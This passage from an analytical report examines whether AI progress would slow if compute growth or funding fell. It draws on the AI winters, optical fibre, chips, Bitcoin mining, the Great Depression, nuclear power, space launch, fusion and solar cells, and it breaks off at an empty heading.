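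The elasticity of substitution measures how easily researchers and computation can replace each other. Suppose the two start at the same level and matter equally, and a developer then increases its number of AI researchers 1,000-fold without adding chips. With an elasticity of 2.6, research effort rises about 330-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it stays below double its starting level, no matter how many researchers the developer adds.

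Whitfill and Wu reached opposite conclusions about whether researchers can substitute for compute, depending on how they measured compute. The elasticity of substitution was 2.58 when they counted all research computing, but about zero when they counted how many experiments a developer could run at the size of its largest models, because those experiments needed more compute as models grew. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

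Neither answer is reliable. The data contain only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. This implies that the number of full-size experiments a developer could run never changed, which especially weakens the second result. The later estimate for OpenAI, in which experiments used nine times as much compute as final runs, suggests that the assumed ratio was badly wrong.

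*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines when AI systems can replace human researchers, but deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it can't show whether progress would continue on fixed hardware. The best available evidence suggests that progress would slow, but by less than Whitfill and colleagues predict, because AI systems already do some useful research.

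### Longer waits for more compute

Compute growth may slow even if investors stay enthusiastic. Epoch AI argues that few investors will pay for a thousandfold increase in computing all at once, because the returns are too uncertain. They prefer to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, then see how much the resulting models earn before deciding whether to pay for more. Each step takes longer as projects get larger.

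| A developer's investment in computing | Main task | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| About $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| About $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | About 2 years |
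| About $300 billion | Building a new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait for computing. If the 2025 trend continued, a developer would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing around 2030, but the longer waits would delay this until about 2035.

Elon Musk's company xAI finished the first stage of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, although such projects typically took one to two years. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the world's largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so the longer waits have not yet slowed the biggest sites. But developers planned many of those sites years ago, and a delay in starting new ones would show only later. Local opposition can also stop funded projects. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that such opposition led to the cancellation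 of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

For a while, leading developers can expand their computing faster than the world's chip supply grows if they take a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI. As that share approaches its limit, their computing can grow only as fast as the total, and Epoch AI says the industry is already investing close to $1 trillion a year.

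Long construction times would also delay the effects of a crash. If a data centre is nearly complete when funding stops, its owner will usually do better to finish than abandon it. Developers' computing capacity could therefore keep growing for a year or two after investors stopped paying for new projects. Growth could then stop suddenly, because nobody would have started building the data centres needed to continue it.

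## What happened when funding fell in computing and telecommunications

AI developers have not yet had to work through a fall in funding, but researchers and companies in older technologies have. Their experience is hard to interpret because investors often leave when a technology stops improving. Suppose a field improves by 30% a year until a technical obstacle cuts the pace to 10%. Two years later, its funders lose patience and withdraw half the money. Progress will be slower after the cut than during the boom, but the obstacle had already slowed it and the cut may have had no effect.

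A convincing test of whether funding cuts slow progress needs a cut with an outside cause, such as a war or a bank failure. It also needs consistent measurements of progress from before and after the cut, over enough years for delayed effects to appear. It should include a similar technology that kept its funding. If annual progress drops from 30% to 18% in the technology that lost funding and from 30% to 25% in the other, the cut explains about 7 of the 12 percentage points lost. None of the cases below meets all of these conditions.

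### The AI winters

An AI winter is a period in which AI loses funding and public interest. In 1972 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council, which had helped fund the country's leading AI laboratory, at Edinburgh. He supported work on automation and on computer models of the brain, but was highly critical of basic research in robotics and language. Howe (2007) writes in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* that after the report came out in 1973, British academics had a massive loss of confidence in AI that lasted a decade.

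By the early 1970s, before Lighthill started, the council was concerned that British AI wasn't delivering the promised results, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). It also knew that the senior staff at Edinburgh were quarrelling, and Howe presents the review as its reaction to those quarrels. In *What is science for?* (2020), Agar shows that the council gave Lighthill early guidance, and argues that his criticism came from his career-long belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, writing that the council wanted the report to justify withdrawing money from one Edinburgh laboratory. The disappointing results could not count as an outside cause, though the quarrels and Lighthill's beliefs could.

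Those results had a technical explanation. Many AI programs of the time searched through sequences of steps, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. With ten options at every step, a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead. Lighthill made this point about programs that prove theorems. Researchers with more money for the same methods would have run into the same problem.

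It is hard to say how much Britain cut. *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024) reports that Edinburgh's AI department had only four academic staff by 1979. That number exaggerates the loss, because the university had moved one founder's work into a separate unit, another founder had left for Sussex, and two more researchers moved to the computer science department in 1979. An introduction to the *Lighthill 1973 Report* says that research continued, but that nobody attempted another major British programme until September 1982.

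The small department still produced important work. David Warren and his colleagues wrote a fast, reliable version of the programming language Prolog, and others built a program that solved school mechanics problems written in English. Howe says that Edinburgh's Prolog strongly influenced Japan's Fifth Generation computing project of the 1980s. Britain responded with the Alvey research programme, which allowed the Edinburgh department to grow from four academic staff to fifteen. Work done after the cuts therefore helped to restore funding. But nobody measured the pace of British AI research before and after 1973, so the work that the cuts prevented is unknown.

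In the United States, the pressure on AI funding came more clearly from outside the field. During the Vietnam War, Congress restricted the military to research with a direct military use because lawmakers were worried about the military's influence on universities. They had no particular complaint about AI. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) dates the law to 1969, while Haigh dates the rule for DARPA, the military research agency, to 1973. The National Research Council found that DARPA's AI funding for its three main universities did not "cease or even diminish much", though the agency moved money out of robotics and demanded more practical results.

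Haigh argues that AI had no winter in the 1970s. Membership of the main American association for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, much faster than membership of its parent society. This is good evidence that the field kept growing, but it doesn't show how much progress the research made.

DARPA spent $3 million a year for five years from 1971 on the main speech recognition programme, then dropped a planned second stage after a dispute about whether the systems had passed their tests. One system came close to the original goals and may have exceeded them, so this cut had less to do with a lack of progress than most cuts did. DARPA did not fund speech research on a large scale again until 1984.

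IBM continued the work. Two researchers from the DARPA programme, James and Janet Baker, went there in 1975 and wrote a program that had a vocabulary of 1,000 words but needed about an hour to decode a sentence on a mainframe. If the sentence took four seconds to say, the program needed a computer 900 times as fast to keep up with the speaker. If computer speed doubles every two years, that takes about 20 years. In 1997 the Bakers' own company released a program for personal computers that recognised continuous speech and had a vocabulary of 23,000 words. The timing fits the estimate partly by luck, because methods also improved and personal computers were initially far slower than mainframes. But it suggests that a second stage at DARPA could have produced better methods without making a usable product available many years sooner.

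The winter that began in the late 1980s was more severe. In 1983 DARPA had announced the Strategic Computing Program, with a planned budget of $1 billion over ten years. Companies rushed to sell expert systems, which stored a specialist's knowledge as hundreds of rules. Others sold Lisp machines, expensive computers built to run Lisp, the programming language AI researchers preferred. According to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, DARPA abandoned its flagship project for a self-driving military vehicle at the end of 1987 and later moved its computer research towards numerical supercomputing.

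Federal spending on AI fell later than the story of a 1987 crash implies. Including Strategic Computing, it rose from $106 million in 1984 to $257 million in 1987 and $274 million in 1988. DARPA's spending on basic AI research did fall in 1988, from $44 million to $36 million. DARPA's information sciences budget then dropped from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. That budget also paid for work outside AI, and DARPA funded AI through other programmes, so the drop doesn't measure the total cut to AI funding.

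Expert systems had disappointed before funding fell. Digital Equipment, a computer maker, said that its expert systems saved more than $40 million a year, but by 1989 it needed 59 technical staff to maintain them, which few companies could afford. A general shortage of money can't explain why expert systems failed, because relational databases thrived at about the same time, and university-linked start-ups sold them to the same kinds of customers. Haigh notes that Reagan-era budget cuts also contributed to the scaling back of Strategic Computing, but he lists them after the disappointing projects.

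Lisp machines lost their market to ordinary engineering workstations, especially those from Sun Microsystems, which became good enough to run the same programs for less money. Suppose a special machine is four times as fast as an ordinary one at the same price, but its maker sells too few to pay for a new design. If ordinary machines double in speed every two years, they catch up in four years. Engineers, banks and owners of personal computers paid for the improvement in ordinary computers, which continued throughout both AI winters. Intel's leading processor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, 134,000 in 1982 and 7.5 million in 1997.

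Much of the AI research continued under other names. Researchers called their work on neural networks, the basis of today's models, "machine learning" or "pattern recognition". The number of AI-related American patents rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, though a change in the rules for patenting software accounts for some of the increase. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. These facts suggest that the field didn't stop completely, but they don't show how fast it would have moved with more money.

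AI researchers in the 1980s could wait for faster computers that other people were paying for. But AI companies now account for most of Nvidia's sales and perhaps half of TSMC's leading-edge sales, so a new AI winter would also reduce the money available for chip development.

### Optical fibre after 2001

Telecommunications companies laid far too much optical fibre in the late 1990s, partly because they believed internet traffic was doubling every hundred days. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko showed at the time that it was doubling about once a year. When the market collapsed, most of the new fibre carried no traffic. Sales at Lucent, which owned Bell Labs and was one of the largest equipment makers, fell from $21.3 billion in its 2001 financial year to $8.5 billion in 2003. Its research spending fell from about $3.5 billion to $1.5 billion.

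This is a better test than the AI winters, because investors did not leave over a lack of technical progress. In March 2001, during the crash, two companies announced laboratory records of more than 10 trillion bits per second through a single fibre. Engineers have kept such records for decades, and the table uses those for ordinary single-core fibre.

| Year | Record capacity (trillion bits per second) | Growth per year since the previous row |
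|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1.1 | |
| 2001 | 10.9 | 58% |
| 2007 | 25.6 | 15% |
| 2011 | 101.7 | 41% |
| 2024 | 402 | 11% |

Growth slowed sharply just after the crash, as we would expect if the lost research mattered. But engineers had also used up the easiest source of improvement, which in the 1990s was adding more colours of light, each carrying its own signal. The Japanese company NEC sent 273 colours at once in its 2001 record, filling most of the spectrum that the available amplifiers could boost. After that, engineers had to fit more bits into each slice of spectrum.

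The mathematician Claude Shannon had worked out in 1948 how hard this is. If B is the width of the spectrum and S/N is the ratio of signal to noise, the greatest possible capacity is

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

Doubling the spectrum doubles the capacity, but fitting twice as many bits into each slice of spectrum requires a much higher signal-to-noise ratio. The ratio has to rise from 3 to 15 to go from two bits to four, and from 15 to 255 to go from four to eight. Stronger light helps only up to a point, because intense light distorts signals in glass.

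The recovery between 2007 and 2011 came from coherent receivers, which read the phase and polarisation of light as well as its brightness. They need chips that process tens of billions of samples a second. The Canadian company Nortel began selling them in 2008, using a 90-nanometre chip, a generation Intel had introduced only in about 2004. More money for fibre research in 2001 could have paid for better preparation, but it could not easily have produced that chip five years early. Nortel's engineers kept the project going through years of losses, and a competitor bought the business after Nortel went bankrupt in 2009.

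The best evidence for physical limits is that growth was slower after 2011, when cloud companies were spending heavily on networks, than in the years just after the crash. The glut of unused fibre also slowed growth, since network owners who needed more capacity could switch on a spare fibre instead of buying better equipment. The lost investment probably delayed some improvements by a few years, but it can't explain most of the long-run slowdown.

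### Chip downturns

Chipmakers went through the same crash. Worldwide chip sales fell 32% in 2001, from $204 billion to $139 billion, according to the industry's trade statistics. They fell again in 2009, by 9%, during the financial crisis. The companies' annual reports show that chipmakers responded very differently from Lucent.

| Company and period | Sales | Research | Capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|
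| Intel, 2000 to 2002 | −21% | +4% | −30% |
| TSMC, 2008 to 2009 | −11% | About flat | +42% |
| Micron, 2022 to 2023 | −50% | Flat | Down by more than a third |

How much a company invests in a downturn can depend heavily on what its managers expect. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, returned as chief executive during the crisis in 2009 and raised investment because he expected demand for phone chips to grow. Intel announced a $7 billion programme to equip its American factories in February 2009, one of the worst months of the recession.

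New generations mostly arrived on time. Intel introduced its 130-nanometre process in 2001, and new ones in early 2004, around the start of 2006, at the end of 2007, in early 2010 and in spring 2012. The gaps ranged from just under two years to a little over two and a half. The longest followed the slump of 2001, which may have delayed Intel by a few months, but the pace hardly changed after 2009. Intel's worst delay, with its 10-nanometre process, came later, when the company's sales were at or near record levels. Because companies kept up their research budgets, these slumps are weak evidence of what happens when research is cut, but they do show that a one- or two-year fall in sales doesn't automatically lead to such cuts.

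In December 2022, the memory chip maker Micron told investors that it would slow production of its newest DRAM because of weak demand, which would delay the following generation from 2024 to 2025. It also postponed its next generation of flash memory. Prices had collapsed because of a glut, not because the technology had failed. So a slump can delay a generation by about a year without any cut in the research budget, because a manufacturer with too many chips to sell has little reason to start making cheaper ones.

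The fibre and chip industries lost customers in the same crash, but only the fibre companies made deep cuts in research, and only growth in fibre capacity slowed sharply. This fits the view that research budgets matter more than sales. The evidence is weak, because fibre engineers also faced a physical limit in 2001 that chip engineers did not.

### Bitcoin mining chips

Bitcoin comes closer to an ideal test than the other cases in two respects. First, mining chips repeat one fixed calculation, called a hash, so the energy a chip needs for a trillion hashes is a consistent measure of progress. Second, the network rewards miners with new coins, so the price of the coin largely determines what they can pay for chips, and that price rises and falls for reasons that have almost nothing to do with chip design. The price fell by more than 80% from late 2013 to early 2015, by 84% during 2018 and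 by 77% from late 2021 to late 2022.

The machines below come from Bitmain, the largest maker, and the energy figures are its own.

| Machine | On sale | Process (nanometres) | Joules per trillion hashes | Yearly gain in hashes per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Late 2013 | 55 | 2,000 | |
| S7 | Autumn 2015 | 28 | 250 | About 3-fold |
| S9 | Mid-2016 | 16 | 98 | More than 3-fold |
| S15 | Late 2018 | 7 | 57 | 24% |
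| S19 Pro | Mid-2020 | 7 | 29.5 | About 60% |
| S19 XP | Mid-2022 | 5 | 21.5 | About 16% |
| S21 | Early 2024 | 5 | 17.5 | About 15% |

The efficiency of Bitcoin mining hardware did not follow the coin's price. It improved eightfold from late 2013 to autumn 2015, mostly while the price was falling. Bitmain then sold the S9 with only minor changes through the whole boom of 2017, and efficiency improved quickly again after the crash of 2018. Chips take time to design, so money from 2017 may have paid for some of the later gains. But such a delay explains the rapid progress of 2014 and 2015 less well, because the industry was barely a year old when the price began to fall.

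Designers of the early mining chips started with old manufacturing processes and moved to newer ones that phone makers and other customers had already paid for. *The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) attributes most of the early gains to better transistors, and less than a factor of two to better design. Once mining chips reached the newest processes, they improved much more slowly, in good years and bad.

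A low price can also make efficiency more valuable. Suppose electricity costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. For each trillion hashes per second, an S9 uses 12 cents of electricity a day and an S15 uses 7 cents. If that computing earns 40 cents a day, both machines are very profitable, and a miner will buy whichever is available. If it earns 12 cents, the S9 makes nothing and the S15 still makes 5 cents. In a slump, miners therefore buy fewer machines but have a strong reason to want more efficient ones. AI companies with high electricity bills might respond in a similar way.

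A small group of designers kept improving Bitcoin mining chips through severe slumps, but others were paying for new manufacturing processes, so we can't infer from this case what would happen if the biggest customers for those processes disappeared.

### The Great Depression

The strongest historical argument against the importance of money comes from the Great Depression. Alexander Field (2003), in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, argues that American technology advanced faster in the 1930s than in any other decade. He found that total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) grew 2.3% a year in the private non-farm economy from 1929 to 1941, compared with 2.0% in the 1920s and 1.9% from 1948 to 1973.

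Productivity can rise in a slump because the worst factories close. To limit this effect, Field compared 1929 with 1941, when the economy had largely recovered, rather than with a year in the middle of the Depression. He credits new materials, chemicals and electrical equipment for the productivity growth, along with the government's road building, which made transport and distribution more efficient.

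Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2019) reject the claim that the 1930s had the fastest productivity growth of the century. In *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, they recalculated productivity with better data on workers' skills and more industries. Field's own figures also show that productivity growth in manufacturing fell from 5.1% a year in the 1920s to 2.6% in the 1930s. The 1930s were a good decade for technology on either account, but they may not have been the best.

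American manufacturers also hired more researchers in those years, going from about 6,300 research scientists and engineers in 1927 to 10,900 in 1933 and 27,800 in 1940. The decade Field studied is therefore a strong counterexample to the claim that a collapse in sales must stop progress, but it doesn't show that progress continues when research money disappears.

*Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation During the Great Depression?* (Nanda and Nicholas, 2014) compared companies with research laboratories in different counties. Companies produced fewer and less influential patents where more banks failed, particularly in industries that needed expensive buildings and machines. The total effect was limited because many research companies needed less capital or were in places where fewer banks failed. *Crisis Innovation* found a similar pattern among independent entrepreneurs.

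These comparisons come closest to the ideal test because the shock came from the banking system and some companies were less affected than others. Their main weakness is that some banks may have failed because local businesses were already in trouble. The comparisons also help reconcile the two sides, since innovation fell where companies lost access to money, while the national total held up because large companies elsewhere could pay for research from their own profits. Chipmaking needs more capital than almost any industry of the 1930s did, so a chipmaker that relied on lenders would be badly exposed to a loss of funding, while one with TSMC's profits would be much less exposed.

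### The cases compared

| Case | Fall in money | Change in pace | Confidence that the fall caused the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| British AI after 1973 | Total unknown; four academic staff left in Edinburgh's department by 1979 | Nobody measured it; important work continued on a small scale | Low to moderate, because the council was already disappointed |
| American AI in the 1970s | Little overall; robotics and speech lost funds | The field kept growing | Low |
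| American AI after 1987 | DARPA's information sciences budget down 37% from 1991 to 1996 | Nobody measured it; patents rose | Low, because the products had already disappointed |
| Optical fibre after 2001 | Lucent's research down about 58% in two years | Growth in record capacity fell from 58% to 15% a year | Moderate for a delay of a few years; low for the long-run slowdown |
| Chips in 2001 and 2009 | Sales down 32% and 9%; research at Intel and TSMC held steady | At most a few months' delay at Intel after 2001; none clear after 2009 | Low, because any slowdown was small |
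| Memory chips in 2022–2023 | Micron's sales down 50%; its research flat | Next DRAM generation about a year late | High |
| Bitcoin mining chips | Coin price down about 80% three times | No consistent slowdown | High that the coin's price did not set the pace |
| American industry in the 1930s | Credit collapsed in some counties; research employment rose nationally | Patenting fell where banks failed; national productivity grew quickly | Fairly high for the local falls |

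## What happened to technologies that were no longer built

A producer that stops completely can lose the ability to make its product. Workers find other jobs, suppliers close or turn to other customers, and written instructions rarely contain everything the workers knew. Intel, TSMC and Micron kept their factories running through every slump, so their engineers stayed in practice.

The United States lost the ability to make Fogbank, a secret material used in some of its nuclear warheads. A plant in Tennessee made Fogbank until 1989. When the government needed more in the 2000s, it had few records of the process, and most of the people who knew it had retired or left, as the Government Accountability Office reported in 2009. Engineers built a new plant and followed the old process as well as they could, but the material came out wrong. They eventually discovered that modern purification removed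 an impurity the original product had depended on. The earlier workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so even complete records would not have included it.

### Experience that wears off

Under Wright's law, experience is a running total that never falls. Economists who study organisational forgetting, the loss of production know-how when output falls or stops, use a different equation:

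Z(t) = δ × Z(t−1) + Q(t)

Here Z(t) is experience in month t, Q(t) is that month's output, and δ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. If δ is 1, no experience is lost and the equation gives Wright's running total.

Suppose a factory makes 10 machines a month and keeps 96% of its experience from one month to the next (δ = 0.96). Its experience levels off at 250 machines' worth, where the 4% lost each month equals the 10 machines' worth gained. If the factory closes for three years, it keeps 23% of that experience (0.96^36), or about 58 machines' worth. With the typical learning exponent of 0.32, the first machines after the restart cost 60% more than the last ones before the closure. The cost is still 23% higher after a year of normal production and 6% higher after three years.

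Over those three years, the factory pays about 20% more for its 360 machines than it would have without the stop. The extra cost equals the price of about 70 machines, so the owner could justify spending nearly that much to keep the workers together, if doing so preserved their skills.

The damage is smaller if the factory halves its output for three years instead of closing. Experience falls to about 154 machines and cost rises 17%, whereas under Wright's law, which doesn't include forgetting, cost would still fall. The forgetting equation probably understates the harm from a complete stop, because it describes a gradual loss of experience and leaves out the knowledge lost when suppliers close.

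### Shipyards and an airliner

In 1990, Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple found that American wartime shipyards had very quickly lost what they learned from experience. The physicist César Hidalgo, whom kingcnut quotes in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, puts their estimate of the loss at 15% to 25% a month. At 25%, about 3% of a yard's experience would remain after a year.

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, returned to the original records and found a much slower rate of forgetting, which "may well be zero". Hidalgo gives Thompson's rate as 3% to 6% a month, which would leave between 48% and 69% of experience after a year. Thompson's data allowed for changes in the mix of ships. Otherwise, a yard that switched to a more complicated ship would appear to have forgotten something.

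Stronger evidence comes from the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body jet that Benkard studied in *Learning and Forgetting*. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984, at a rate that varied from 4 to 42 a year. By the 112th plane, in the fifth year, the labour hours needed per plane had fallen to about a sixth of their original level. They then rose as a slump in air travel cut production, and peaked again in 1980, when output had recovered.

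The timing of that peak fits forgetting better than it fits idle workers. Hours per plane peaked as Lockheed expanded again and had to train people. If the cause had been staff with too little to do, hours per plane should have been highest when output was lowest. Lockheed's union agreement made training harder, because existing employees could move into vacant jobs ahead of outsiders, so one vacancy could put as many as ten people into new positions.

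Benkard estimates that 61% of Lockheed's experience survived from one year to the next, which is equivalent to the monthly δ of 0.96 in the factory example. He also found that only about 70% of it carried over to a shorter version of the plane, so the first shorter plane took about 25% more labour than an older model would have. He calculates that building a single model at 40 planes a year instead of 20 would have reduced average labour by 13%, because workers would have had less time to forget.

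Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, argue that such estimates of forgetting are too high. According to Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, they compared the L-1011 with the MD-80, a plane from McDonnell Douglas, where two of them had worked. At both companies, costs rose slightly around a strike and soon returned to normal. Strikes, shortages of parts and airlines' demands for spares from unfinished planes explained the MD-80's costs very well. They had no data on shortages for the L-1011 and used a substitute measure, but including it also left less of the plane's costs to attribute to forgetting.

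Their objection weakens the case for a forgetting rate as high as Benkard's. But strikes are a poor test of the effects of a long production halt, since supervisors keep working and most strikers come back. Staff who leave for good take their experience with them. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, a study of ambulance companies, found that staff turnover caused twice as much forgetting as the fading of individual skills.

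Lafond and colleagues also allowed for forgetting in their data on American war production. The data on hours of work fitted best with a δ of 0.91, which would leave only a third of experience after a year. However, allowing for forgetting hardly improved the fit, and it raised the share of progress due to time only from 33% to 46%. They couldn't apply forgetting properly to experience from before the war, because they had no record of when companies had gained it.

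Benkard notes that researchers had documented forgetting only in labour-intensive businesses with high staff turnover. In chipmaking, much of the learning consists of adjusting processes, and a company can keep the settings and the machines when people leave. Chipmakers may therefore forget more slowly than aircraft makers, although Fogbank shows that a written process may not be enough to preserve what a company has learned.

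### Nuclear power

Most of the increase in the cost of American nuclear plants came while the industry was still building them, though the industry is often used as an example of lost practice. IFP, an American think tank, reports that plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity or less, in 2010 dollars. Plants begun ten years later cost nine times as much. Utilities then started almost no reactors for three decades.

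AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* attributes the reversal to safety regulation. Costs and construction times rose sharply for reactors that were unfinished when the Three Mile Island plant had a serious accident in 1979. But St. Lucie-2, in Florida, took only six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. National rules alone can't explain why other plants cost so much more. Utilities had also made 40% of all American reactor cancellations before the accident.

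IFP estimates that Vogtle in Georgia, where American companies began building reactors again, cost about $6,000 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars before interest. That is about twice the cost of St. Lucie-2 but less than that of plants begun in the late 1970s. If lost practice caused the whole difference from St. Lucie-2, the long gap in building about doubled the cost, whereas costs rose ninefold during the earlier building boom. Some of the difference must have other causes, since Vogtle also used a new design.

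France built reactors in long series. Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that reactors in its 900-megawatt series typically took 65 to 90 months to build, and that their costs rose only modestly. Costs rose more when France changed to more complex designs. In 2010, Arnulf Grubler called the French experience "negative learning by doing" because costs rose as the country built more. Repeating a design seems to have limited the increases, but costs did not fall as Wright's law would predict.

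France then provided a clearer case of lost practice. It began building a reactor in 1991 and did not begin another until Flamanville 3 in 2007. The utility EDF expected to finish in five years for €3.3 billion, but took 17 years and spent about four times as much. In a 2019 review, the industrialist Jean-Martin Folz partly blamed a widespread loss of skills. He also blamed an unrealistic budget and a design that was far from complete when work began, so the gap in construction explains only part of the overrun.

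South Korea kept building nuclear reactors, and it was the only one of seven countries studied where construction costs fell continuously, according to *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016). The paper covers 349 reactors, or 58% of all those built. South Korea began by importing large, proven reactors, and a single utility designs, builds and runs its plants. The paper concludes that nuclear technology does not inevitably become more expensive.

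Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) reject that conclusion in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*. They point out that the South Korean figures come from the utility and have not been independently audited. The figures for every country leave out interest during construction, which hides much of the cost of delays. The French figures also leave out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs. Including both that sum and the interest raises the cost of the French programme from €73 billion to €106 billion.

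These are serious objections to the comparison between countries, but reactors would be far cheaper in South Korea than in the United States even if the estimates were well off. Pielke quotes a figure of $2,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt for South Korean reactors, against nearly $10,000 for one of Vogtle's. Steady building probably helped lower South Korea's costs, but low wages and financing may explain some of the gap.

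American reactor costs have not yet come back down. The US Department of Energy estimates that a well-run first project would cost about $6,200 per kilowatt, and that costs may have to fall to about $3,600 before utilities order many reactors. If that took 10 to 20 reactors, as the department suggests it might, costs would have to fall 12% to 15% with each doubling of the number built. That rate is ordinary for factory products, but most countries have not achieved it with reactors.

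### Space launch

Rockets stopped getting cheaper after the Moon landings. NASA ended production of the Saturn V, its Moon rocket, around 1970. The rocket's estimated cost was about $5,000 to $10,000 per kilogram to low orbit, in today's money. NASA expected the rocket's successor, the Space Shuttle, to be cheap because it would fly about once a week, but it never flew more than nine times in a year. Harry Jones of NASA estimated in 2018 that the Shuttle had cost about $54,500 per kilogram. The average for other launches stayed near $18,500 from 1970 to 2000.

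SpaceX's Falcon 9 brought the launch price down to about $2,700 per kilogram in 2018, based on its advertised price and maximum load. That figure is slightly low, because the rocket can carry its maximum load only if SpaceX gives up the reusable first stage. With a load that allows recovery, the price is closer to $3,700 per kilogram, still about 80% below the old average.

Incentives explain the plateau better than a shortage of practice does. The Soviet Union had plenty of practice, launching 80 to 100 rockets in most years of the 1970s and 1980s, many of them from a family that had flown since 1957, but it made no comparable breakthrough in cost. Governments were the main buyers, and the American government often reimbursed contractors' costs and added a fee, so a company that made its rocket cheaper could earn less. The American government also planned to replace most other rockets with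 the Shuttle, until the Challenger accident in 1986 showed how risky it was to depend on one vehicle.

The plateau ended when NASA began offering fixed payments for deliveries to the International Space Station. In 2008 it gave SpaceX a $1.6 billion contract for 12 cargo flights, so the company had an assured customer and could keep whatever it saved. SpaceX spent about $390 million developing its first two rockets, whereas NASA's cost model estimated $1.7 billion to $4 billion for Falcon 9 alone. In 2017 the company flew a used first stage, and it later filled many of its flights with its own Starlink internet satellites.

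SpaceX began building rockets more than thirty years after the Saturn V production line closed, but it didn't have to rediscover how, because other space programmes had kept some of the knowledge in use. Its chief engine designer came from TRW, which had built the lunar lander's descent engine, and the Falcon engines use the same type of fuel injector.

### Fusion

Fusion researchers try to get energy by joining light atomic nuclei in a very hot gas, or plasma. They measure progress by the triple product:

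triple product = density × temperature × confinement time

Confinement time is how long the plasma holds its heat. A plasma of the usual fuel needs a triple product of about 3 × 10^21 keV·s/m³ to stay hot without outside heating.

Between about 1970 and 1996, the record rose roughly 10,000-fold, doubling about every two years. Japan's JT-60U, a tokamak (a ring-shaped machine that holds plasma with magnets), then reached 1.5 × 10^21. No tokamak beat that record in the next 25 years.

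The American budget for magnetic fusion fell by about two-thirds between 1984 and 1997, after adjusting for inflation. In 1986 the government finished a $372 million fusion machine in California and closed it without running any experiments. The fusion record still kept rising for another decade, because the United States, Europe and Japan had started their largest tokamaks in the 1970s. The cuts would therefore have seemed harmless to anyone who judged them by the results of those ten years.

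The cuts explain only part of the long plateau. A better tokamak had to be much larger, and no country wanted to pay for it alone. In 2006, seven partners, including the European Union and the United States, agreed to build one in France, called ITER. They have committed more than €20 billion, but research operations are now expected to begin in 2034. Money has been plentiful compared with the 1990s, but progress has still been slow because each step requires such a large machine.

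Money and technology from other fields have helped fusion researchers make progress without waiting for ITER. In December 2022 an American laser facility, which the government had built mainly for nuclear weapons research, got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a fuel pellet after delivering 2.05 megajoules of laser light. The lasers used about 300 megajoules of electricity, so this was far from a power plant. Private companies are building smaller tokamaks with a new kind of superconducting tape, which manufacturers also sell for power cables and other magnets. At a fixed ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, doubling the magnetic field raises fusion power per unit of volume 16-fold, so stronger magnets can partly make up for a smaller size.

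### Solar cells

Solar cells kept improving in other countries after the United States cut funding for them. The United States made most of the world's solar cells in 1980. President Reagan's administration then cut federal spending on solar research, which fell by about three-quarters over the decade, and a tax credit for household systems ended in 1985. Oil prices collapsed the next year, which made solar power less attractive everywhere. By 1990 the American share of world production had fallen to about a third.

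World production of solar cells grew from about 7 megawatts in 1980 to 46 in 1990 and nearly 290 in 2000. Japanese companies put the cells in pocket calculators, whose buyers would pay far more per unit of electricity than a power company would. ARCO Solar, the largest American maker, was losing money, but the German company Siemens bought it in 1990 and kept it in production. Japan began subsidising household solar roofs in 1994, and a German law of 2000 guaranteed owners a high price for their electricity for 20 years. Chinese manufacturers expanded to supply the German market, and several of their founders and engineers had trained at a university laboratory in Sydney.

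The price of solar panels did not rise after the American cuts, though it later fell more slowly. Adjusted for inflation, it fell from about $100 per watt in 1976 to about $10 in 1988, a fall of about 17% a year. It then took until 2000 to halve, at about 6% a year. By 2019 it was below 50 cents.

Slower growth in production could explain the slowdown. The total number of panels ever made grew about sevenfold between 1988 and 2000, or nearly three doublings. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, that growth would roughly halve the price, as happened. This doesn't prove that production caused the decline, but we don't need forgetting to explain the slower progress. If the United States had kept up its support, the cheap panels of the 2010s might have arrived some years earlier.

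### Suppliers, buyers and shared inputs

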